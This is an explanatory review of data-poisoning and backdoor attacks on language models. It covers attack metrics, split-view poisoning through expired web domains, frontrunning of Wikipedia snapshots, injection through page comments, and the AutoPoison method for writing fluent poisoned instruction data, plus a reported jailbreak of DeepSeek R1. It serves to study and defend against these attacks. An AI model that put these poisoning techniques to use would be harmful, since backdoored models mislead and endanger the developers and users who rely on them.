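# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on fine-tuned language models: what the studies show about attack efficiency

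## Fine-tuning, poisoning, backdoors and the measures of attack efficiency

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. If that behaviour appears only when a particular word, phrase, topic or other condition is present, it is called a backdoor, and whatever activates it is called the trigger. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, give attackers many opportunities for both because they learn from far more text than their developers could write or read.

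Much of the research concerns attack efficiency, meaning how much effect an attacker gets from a given amount of resources. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces backdoors to a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, so that the classifier later put any patched image into the attacker's chosen class. At about the same time, Chen and colleagues introduced a version that blended the trigger into the training data.

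### Where outside data enters training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts each next token well. Most leading companies do not publish their training data, so the clearest accounts come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. The next stage used 100 billion tokens of more selective text, much of it mathematics, code and question-answering, and the one after that used long documents. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model trained in nearly the same sequence of stages, starting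 with 7.1 trillion tokens.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers change that by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In instruction tuning, the dataset consists of prompts paired with good responses, and the objective, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, is still to predict the next token. Fine-tuning takes surprisingly little data. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites good results from roughly 10,000 conversations and uses a set of 52,000 examples in its own experiments. Fine-tuning is also relatively quick. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days, of which everything after pretraining and its follow-up stages took about nine. That is probably one reason researchers test poisoning so often in fine-tuning, where it is practical to repeat a run.

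Fine-tuning need not change every weight. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) explains LoRA, a common shortcut that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction, $W' = W + AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries. Such methods are usually called "parameter-efficient fine-tuning". "Efficient" here refers to the computation the trainer saves, not to the resources an attack needs.

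Most developers then train on preferences. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Olmo 3 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a fixed rule can check, such as sums.

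Outsiders can influence the training data at every stage, though by different routes. Pretraining text comes from the public web, sometimes as a snapshot of a site such as Wikipedia and sometimes as a list of addresses whose pages may change before each user downloads them. Instruction data is smaller and better curated, but Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) note in *Pick Your Poison* that developers routinely take it from public collections, crowd workers and user interactions, and Shu and colleagues note that volunteers can join some annotation projects anonymously. According to NIST, preference data may also come from large numbers of participants. When a rule checks the model's answers, there is no annotator who could be dishonest, but the problems the model is given still come from collections that someone else assembled.

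These entry points overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining mix already contained instruction data, so a poisoned instruction set could reach a model before fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats it as demonstrated that attackers can tamper with web text, but describes infiltration of the contractors who write fine-tuning data as less well studied.

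### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Muhamed and colleagues set out a backdoor attack in a form that covers most of the experiments on fine-tuning. The developer has a clean dataset $C$ of $n$ pairs, each a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The attacker chooses a transformation $\tau$ that puts the trigger into a prompt, and a target behaviour $y_{\text{tgt}}$. The poison set $S$ contains $k$ pairs of the form $(\tau(x_i), y_{\text{tgt}})$, and the developer, unaware, trains on both sets together. Adapting the training objective that Zhao and colleagues give, the poisoned weights are

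$$\theta_p=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in C}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\big(f(\tau(x_i);\theta),y_{\text{tgt}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a penalty for assigning low probability to the response in the data. The sum over $C$ trains the model to keep its ordinary answers. The sum over the poisoned pairs trains it to produce the target behaviour, but only on prompts with the trigger. Because the trigger separates the two kinds of prompt, the model can keep both sums low, so a backdoored model can still do well on normal tests. In a refusal backdoor, for instance, every poisoned example pairs a prompt containing a particular phrase with a refusal. The finished model declines any request with that phrase and answers the rest as usual.

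The trigger can be an unusual string of characters, but it can also be a writing style, a topic, or a condition on what the user wants. The type of trigger affects how much the attacker must control after training. NIST describes backdoor attacks as requiring control of both training data and test-time inputs, which is true when the trigger is a patch on an image or a secret phrase. But if the trigger is a topic that people ask about anyway, ordinary users will set it off without the attacker's involvement.

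Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Shu and colleagues altered the responses to ordinary instructions so that the trained model would mention a brand, or refuse harmless requests, in everyday use. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, fit such cases into the same scheme as attacks with an "identity trigger", where $\tau$ leaves the prompt unchanged. Backdoors planted through training data are therefore only one kind of data poisoning. NIST's other categories are availability attacks, which make a model worse at everything, and targeted attacks, which change its output on a few chosen inputs.

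Fendley and colleagues systematically reviewed 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each. They propose that any attack needs four specifications. The poison set is the data points the attacker picks, such as all prompts on politics. The trigger function is the change made to them, and the poison behaviour is the output the attacker wants. The deployment covers whether the attacker tampers with only the data or also the training procedure, and whether the trigger is an identity trigger. They also divide poison sets, triggers and behaviours into "concrete" versions, which a program could check by matching text, and "meta" versions, which depend on meaning. The refusal backdoor above has a concrete trigger. An attack that slants summaries towards a political opinion has a meta behaviour, and evaluators have to decide how to score it.

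### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker controls a few training examples. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can freely write a fixed number of them and wants the model to look normal otherwise. Muhamed and colleagues do not let the attacker change the clean data, the model's architecture or the training algorithm. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) restrict the attacker further in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Their low-resource adversary can change the content at a small number of web addresses, but cannot add addresses to the dataset or edit the captions of its images.

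What an attacker knows is separate from what they control. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they have full knowledge of the training data and the model, and black-box if they know little or nothing about either. Shu and colleagues give their attacker no access to the victim model. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the training procedure and can use it to practice the attack. This assumption may make an attack look easier than it would be against a company that keeps its training procedure secret.

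Some attackers control a whole fine-tuning dataset, such as a person who publishes one for others to use or a customer who uploads one to a company's fine-tuning service. They are limited mainly by whatever inspection the dataset has to pass, rather than by the number or share of poisoned examples. NIST classifies access to a fine-tuning service as control of the model rather than control of data. Experiments can combine the two. For example, Souly and colleagues used a public service for some of their fine-tuning tests and varied how many of the examples were poisoned.

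The attacker with the most control trains a model privately and publishes the weights. NIST and Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and Zhao and colleagues call it weight poisoning. This attacker can change the training objective and use as many poisoned examples as needed, so the number of examples matters much less. The open question is then persistence, which is whether the backdoor still works after someone downloads the model and trains it further. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the attack's success rate on the modified model, $\mathrm{ASR}(\delta(M_p))$, where $M_p$ is the poisoned model and $\delta$ is the fine-tuning or defence applied to it. Persistence also matters for attackers with only a few examples whenever the poison enters early and more training follows.

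### Clean-label and dirty-label poison

A poisoned example has to get past whoever checks the data. The literature describes this with the term "clean-label", which comes from image classification, where a label is the category attached to an image. The term's meaning has since shifted. NIST uses it for attackers who do not control the labels, such as someone who submits a malicious file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus tools label it. Fendley and colleagues instead use it for correctly labelled poison, meaning that a human labeller would have given the same label. They propose a score for this called "human label disagreement", although the indicator in their definition equals one when the labels agree.

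An open-ended question to a chatbot has no single correct label, so Shu and colleagues treat the response as the label and require only that it make sense and be grammatical. Under this rule, a fluent answer that works in a brand name is clean, and a string of random tokens is dirty. This is the meaning of "clean-label" that matters for instruction tuning. A clean-label response can still be misleading or unhelpful, as long as it reads like a plausible answer.

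Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks, according to NIST. In one trigger-word attack that Fendley and colleagues cite, dirty-label poison reached 90% success with 0.145% of the dataset, while the clean-label version needed 1.5%, about ten times as much. An attacker who expects someone to review the data carefully may still prefer a clean-label attack.

### The measures

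The poison count, $k$, is the number of poisoned examples. The poison rate is their share of all training examples:

$$\text{poison rate}=\frac{k}{n+k}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples. Some attackers add examples and others overwrite existing ones, which shifts the arithmetic slightly. Shu and colleagues replace responses inside a set of fixed size, so a rate of 1% means 520 of 52,000 examples. Someone who added poison to 52,000 clean examples would need about 525 to reach the same rate.

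Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Writing $T$ for a set of test prompts that the training data did not include, and $f_S$ for the model trained with poison set $S$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_S(\tau(x))\text{ shows }y_{\text{tgt}}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. A high ASR alone proves little, since a model that misbehaved on every prompt would score 100%. Souly and colleagues pair it with two checks. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the same share for prompts with a similar but wrong trigger, $\tau'$:

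$$\mathrm{CA}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_S(x)\text{ does not show }y_{\text{tgt}}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{NTA}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[f_S(\tau'(x))\text{ does not show }y_{\text{tgt}}\big]$$

A model that reacts to any odd phrase at the end of a prompt could have an ASR and a clean accuracy of 100%. Only an NTA near zero would show that it had not learned the attacker's specific trigger. These checks don't apply to poisoning without a trigger, because the attack targets ordinary prompts. Shu and colleagues instead count how many responses contain the promoted name.

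Papers can use the same label for different measurements. Many use "clean accuracy" for performance on the model's normal task, which can drop even if the target behaviour never appears without the trigger. The definition of success also varies. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attack success rate (ASR) both for single attempts and as "Pass@32", which counts an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts succeeds. A backdoor that fires on 1% of independent attempts would score about 27% on Pass@32. Results also depend on when they are measured. In one of the paper's runs, Pass@32 was 0.2% straight after pretraining and 22.5% after instruction tuning.

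Fendley and colleagues list six metrics: success rate, clean performance, efficiency, persistence, clean label, and stealthiness, which they later split into data stealthiness and model stealthiness. They drew up the list partly because papers used the same terms differently. Some used "stealthiness" to mean that the poison is hard to detect, while others used it to mean that only a small share of the data is poisoned. "Poisoning" only sometimes included control of the training process. Their own review is also somewhat inconsistent, since it defines efficiency and stealthiness as separate metrics but then discusses efficiency as one dimension of stealthiness.

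### Four meanings of "efficient"

Fendley and colleagues define efficiency as the relation between the poison rate and the other metrics, and they recommend plotting it as a curve. This is sensible because returns diminish. In one attack they reproduce, success rose steeply as the poison rate increased from 1% to 5%, then changed little up to 40%. But the poison rate is only one measure of the resources an attacker uses.

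Another measure of efficiency is how few poisoned examples an attack needs. Souly and colleagues make the absolute number of poisoned documents their main variable, and they backdoored models of several sizes with 250. Carlini and colleagues instead estimate the cost of getting data into a training set. For 60 US dollars, they could have bought expired web domains that held 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image-and-caption datasets. In LAION-400M, the smaller one, that is about 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. This estimate doesn't measure how the data would affect a model trained on it.

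Muhamed and colleagues count the trial training runs an attacker needs to find an effective poison set. To learn how well a set works, the attacker must fine-tune a model on it and test the result. There may be very many sets to try. For example, choosing 9 examples from 900 candidates allows about $10^{21}$ combinations. Their search method needs a few hundred runs. An attack that uses few poisoned examples can therefore still take many training runs to prepare.

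The units do not convert into one another without knowing the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, and the poison rate by tokens was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%$$

| Setting | Poison | Whole dataset | Poison rate |
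|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, lowest rate in Shu and colleagues | 520 examples | 52,000 examples | 1% |
| Image-and-caption data, Carlini and colleagues | about 40,000 images | about 400 million images | 0.01% |
| Pretraining, 600 million parameters, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

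The comparison between the top and bottom rows depends on the measure. The pretraining attack used about half as much poison by count and about six thousand times less by share. But if the 520 instruction examples averaged 200 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would total 104,000 tokens, and the instruction-tuning attack would be the smaller by volume of text. Applying a poisoning rate from one setting to the other is just as misleading, because 1% of the 260-billion-token corpus would be about 1.5 million documents.

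Which unit matters depends on who is using it. Someone planting web pages needs to know how many to write and what they cost. A reviewer who spot-checks data cares about the share, because it affects the chance that a sample contains a poisoned example, which the reviewer must then recognise. A random sample of 300 examples from a set with 1% poison will include at least one poisoned example 95% of the time. If clean and poisoned documents are of similar length, a sample of 300 documents from the large corpus would include one about once in 2,000 tries.

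The attacks differ in their effects as well as in the resources they require. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model, rose by more than 50. Shu and colleagues used 520 altered responses to try to make a model insert a name into fluent answers without a trigger. For preference data, Fendley and colleagues cite one study in which the attack needed at least 5% of the examples and another in which 1% was enough, but neither percentage can be compared with a count of 250 without knowing the size of each dataset. A fair ranking would hold the model, the target behaviour and the threshold for success fixed, and vary only the resources the attacker uses.

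## Measurements of real datasets: can an attacker get poisoned data in?

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the training set. Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get it there. They measured how much of several real datasets an attacker could have controlled, and what it would have cost. They also poisoned a private copy of a dataset and used it to train a model that matches images with text. They trained no other models, so they did not backdoor a language model.

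Both of their attacks exploit a gap between when someone checks a web page and when someone copies it for training. In split-view poisoning, the page changes after the check. In frontrunning poisoning, someone copies the page before moderators have had time to check it.

### Split-view poisoning

Many image datasets are too large, or carry too much legal risk, to distribute as files. The images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. Maintainers instead publish an index that lists a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images from those addresses. The content at an address can change after the index is published. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve new images from the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in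 the index, but doesn't need to know when someone will download the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets released between 2010 and 2022. Three contained photographs of named people, and seven paired images with captions. They looked up every domain name in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres in different regions, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar had it on sale that August. They left out names held by resellers because these are often slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how many images a given budget would cover.

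The $60 price for 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M covers one year. For $1,000, Carlini and colleagues put the share at between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. The table in their revised paper has somewhat lower minimums for the same budget:

| Dataset | Release | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
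| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
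| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, so an attacker can buy a larger share of the data. But they are also much smaller. The 0.61% of FaceScrub is about 600 images, while the 0.05% of LAION-400M is about 200,000. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M came out during the study, and $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of it on the day of its release. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, long enough for some domains to lapse.

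The attack only affects people who download a dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, serving error messages instead of images. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary web crawling, they counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

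Carlini and colleagues then tested whether an attacker who can't edit captions could still influence a model. Such an attacker can choose images whose captions already contain the right word. If the attacker replaces 1,000 images captioned as apples with copies of one unrelated picture, a model may learn to call that picture an apple. They simulated this in their own copy of LAION-400M, where 1,000 images are 0.00025% of the total. The model gave six of ten pictures the intended wrong label. In a second test, an image filter wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. All twenty attacks shared one training run, so the results don't show how much success would vary between runs.

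### Frontrunning Wikipedia

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site. It publishes complete snapshots twice a month, and developers train on those. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in a snapshot. But the snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article. If the attacker vandalises the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the vandalism even after moderators have removed it from the site.

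Carlini and colleagues used public edit histories, without making any edits themselves, to estimate how often this would work. They could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. The histories show the true copying time only approximately, which added roughly another 30 minutes of uncertainty. To see how long bad edits last, they took 18 months of edits to the English Wikipedia, identified reversals from the edit comments, and measured the time between each reversal and the previous edit. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour later.

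They combined the two measurements in a lower bound. Suppose the attacker edits article $i$ at time $e_i$, and the software copies it at some point between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The share of edits that reach the snapshot is then at least

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[e_i\le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]\,\Big(1-p_{\text{rev}}\big(e_i,t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the set of articles and $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that someone reverses the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$. An edit counts only if it comes before the earliest possible copying time, and it must then survive until the latest possible one. That explains why the result, 6.5% of articles, is so much lower than 32%.

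Other writers sometimes cite this number as "up to 6.5%", although the formula gives a minimum, and both descriptions are partly right. The estimate could be too low because it uses cautious timing assumptions and counts only one attempt per article. But it leaves out limits on how fast an account can edit and bans on suspicious internet addresses, which Carlini and colleagues expected would keep a real attacker below 6.5%. They also used hindsight to choose how far to shift the edits from the predicted times. The reversals probably also include many ordinary editorial disagreements, which moderators may handle more slowly than obvious vandalism.

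Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were easier to poison than English. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an attacker can better predict when a page will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

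How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore poison only about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents.

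### Hashes, delays and what they miss

The defence against split-view poisoning is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. The maintainer records each image's hash when building the index, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack as long as the maintainer recorded the hash before the attacker replaced the image.

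However, the check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website resized or re-encoded them. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that still passes the check.

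Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now come with hashes of the image contents. They also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But people don't always check hashes when they are available. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

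Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks, and that maintainers have a reason to omit them because stricter checks leave less data. The reviewers were right that the fix was well known, but for anyone assessing a training pipeline, it matters more whether the dataset's builders applied it.

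Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if copying took 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. The second is to delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of reversals caught from 50% to 90% and leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

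Both changes depend on someone noticing the bad edit. An attacker could pick neglected articles or languages with few moderators, use several accounts to restore deleted text, or make changes that look legitimate.

Some organised editing also breaks no rules, so moderators have no reason to remove it. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by a volunteer group that adds sourced material about animal welfare. One of the three belongs to the group. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on text from 118 of the edits and 118 other Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each document helped the model predict text about animal welfare. In all five runs, the ten most influential documents were the group's edits. This is not very surprising, because half of the training documents came from the group and the rest were on unrelated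 subjects. The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the same edits in a corpus of billions of documents. Still, the edits are real, and delaying a snapshot would not remove them.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Almost anyone can publish text that a crawler might collect, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. But developers discard most of what crawlers find, and Carlini and colleagues did not follow their data through that stage. Graf and colleagues did so for one route, comments that strangers post under articles and blog entries. They multiplied three probabilities:

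$$P(\text{include})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{comment is extracted}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}}\approx 0.00134$$

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. For the other two, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and the planted text had little effect on whether pages passed. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with the planted text.

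The result is about 0.13%, which Graf and colleagues point out is twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. To reach that share, an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl. An attacker who wanted only 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number Souly and colleagues used in their pretraining attack, would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments.

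These numbers are probably too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, and many sites that allow comments require a login, review new posts or block automated ones. They also tested only one set of filters, and companies that keep their methods secret may filter differently.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which removes some types of poison better than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of false or slanted claims survived. Rewriting would therefore hinder an attacker planting a nonsense trigger more than one promoting a brand. Advertisements did not get any poison into the data, because the archived copy of a page contains only an empty slot where the advertisement would load.

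Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and compare successive copies of a page to find text that visitors have added. Website owners can help by requiring people to log in before posting.

### How far this carries over to fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning datasets are small enough to avoid the weakness that split-view poisoning exploits. A set of 52,000 instructions and responses fits in one file, so its publisher can distribute the text itself instead of a list of web addresses, and users can check the whole file against a single hash. But a matching hash only proves that the file hasn't changed since publication. Carlini and colleagues assume that whoever maintains a dataset is honest. With instruction data, the attacker may be the publisher or a contributor, and the hash would then match because the poison was in the file from the start.

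Dataset size also affects how much an attacker needs to contribute. One person could write 1% of a 52,000-example set, which is 520 examples, while 1% of LAION-400M is about four million images. The smaller set is easier to check, though, because a company can pay people to read 52,000 examples but not to look through 400 million images.

Paid contributors are harder to study than the domains Carlini and colleagues examined. Domain prices are public, and anyone can look up which domains have expired. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation to learn how easily an attacker could join an annotation team and how many of the attacker's examples would pass review. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less, and this may be why.

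Users are another possible source of poisoned data. The usual example is Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because hostile users had led it to post offensive messages. Tay shows that users will try to corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is weaker evidence about current chatbots because their developers can filter conversations before training on them. A user also can't tell which conversations a developer will select, whereas an attacker on Wikipedia knows that the next snapshot will include every article.

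The most direct route is to publish a finished dataset or model on a public hub and wait for others to use it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese site TechNews. This price covers only making the model, and the attacker would still have to persuade people to download it. Carlini and colleagues measured downloads of image datasets by counting requests to their domains.

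### Documented cases

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset, so they looked for traces of one. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain, owned by a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images across 4.2 million domains had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. This is reassuring about one attack method in two datasets, but the LAION-400M check covered only a small sample of the changed domains.

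An attack on a language model would be harder to confirm, because outsiders rarely see the training data and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger. A convincing case would need evidence that the poisoned examples were in the training data and that they changed the released model. Many incidents that people have called data poisoning since 2023 lack evidence of one or both.

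Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, make perhaps the most specific claim. They found a request that made DeepSeek's R1 model ignore its safety rules, and they concluded that R1 had learned to do this from material that Pliny had posted in a public code repository. They inferred this from R1's answers alone, with no access to the training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek, and models sometimes break their rules without having been poisoned.

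The OECD incident database entry *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in large models. If accurate, this would be a much bigger case, but the summary is AI-generated and doesn't identify a model or dataset that anyone could check.

There is better evidence that slanted text reaches training corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds 118 million articles from state-controlled media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. But governments publish this material openly as news, and its presence doesn't show that they wrote it to influence language models.

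Several of the best-known stories involve search rather than training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search, because a day is far too short for companies to collect it, retrain their models and release them. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed false text to AI companies' crawlers. The article's main example is a DuckDuckGo AI search summary that said US president Donald Trump had died of rabies. In both cases, a system could pick up the false claim from a page without any change to its weights, and removing the page might be enough to correct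 the answer. The same text could still enter a later training set, but neither story shows that it did.

Malware in model files is a separate problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes hidden code in a file, which can run on the computer of whoever loads it, from a backdoor that the model has learned. Ordinary security scanners look for hidden code, so they miss a learned backdoor, which is only a pattern in the weights. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites the discovery in May 2026 of malware in a model repository that was then number one on the trending list of Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. That attack did not require poisoned training data, but it shows that a malicious upload can become popular, which Paxton-Fear's demonstration did not show.

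## Shu et al. 2023: changing a model's answers through instruction-tuning data

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* examines attacks in which poisoned training data makes a model do something that benefits the attacker, such as advertising a product, while it continues to answer questions fluently. Shu and colleagues call a model "exploitable" if poisoned data can do this to it. Most earlier attacks tried to make a model fail. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) also took that approach in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, using a trigger phrase to spoil a model's predictions.

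Shu and colleagues call their brand-promotion attack content injection and their refusal attack over-refusal. They describe over-refusal as making a model less helpful in "certain selected situations", but they don't select any situations in their experiments. The poisoned examples use a random sample of ordinary instructions, and the trained model also promotes the brand or refuses when given ordinary instructions, so neither attack is a backdoor in the strict sense.

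### How AutoPoison writes its examples

The method, AutoPoison, uses a second language model, which Shu and colleagues call the oracle. The attacker takes a clean example with instruction $p$ and response $r$, and asks the oracle for a response to $p$ that shows the target behaviour. The new response, $r_{\text{adv}}$, then replaces the old one:

$$(p,\,r)\;\longrightarrow\;(p,\,r_{\text{adv}})$$

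The attacker's request to the oracle never enters the dataset, so a reviewer sees an ordinary question with a fluent answer that mentions a brand. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo as the oracle, but Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, worked about as well in a test of content injection. An attacker therefore doesn't need a commercial service, whose provider might notice the misuse.

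Shu and colleagues argue that text from a language model also makes efficient poison, because other language models find it predictable. Fine-tuning lowers the loss

$$-\sum_{t}\log P\big(r_t\mid p,\,r_{<t}\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the response's token at position $t$ and $r_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token that the model already expects adds little to this sum and changes the weights little. Most of a fluent response is made of such tokens, so training mainly has to raise the probability of the few that carry the new behaviour.

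For comparison, Shu et al. made a second set of poisoned examples by hand. For content injection, they inserted the same short phrase at a random point in each original response. For over-refusal, they replaced every response with the same polite refusal. They scored all 5,200 candidate examples on perplexity, coherence and MAUVE. Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. Coherence is the similarity between the instruction and the response, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors. MAUVE measures how closely a set of responses as a whole resembles the originals, with a maximum of 1.

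| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Content injection, by hand | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Content injection, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Over-refusal, by hand | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
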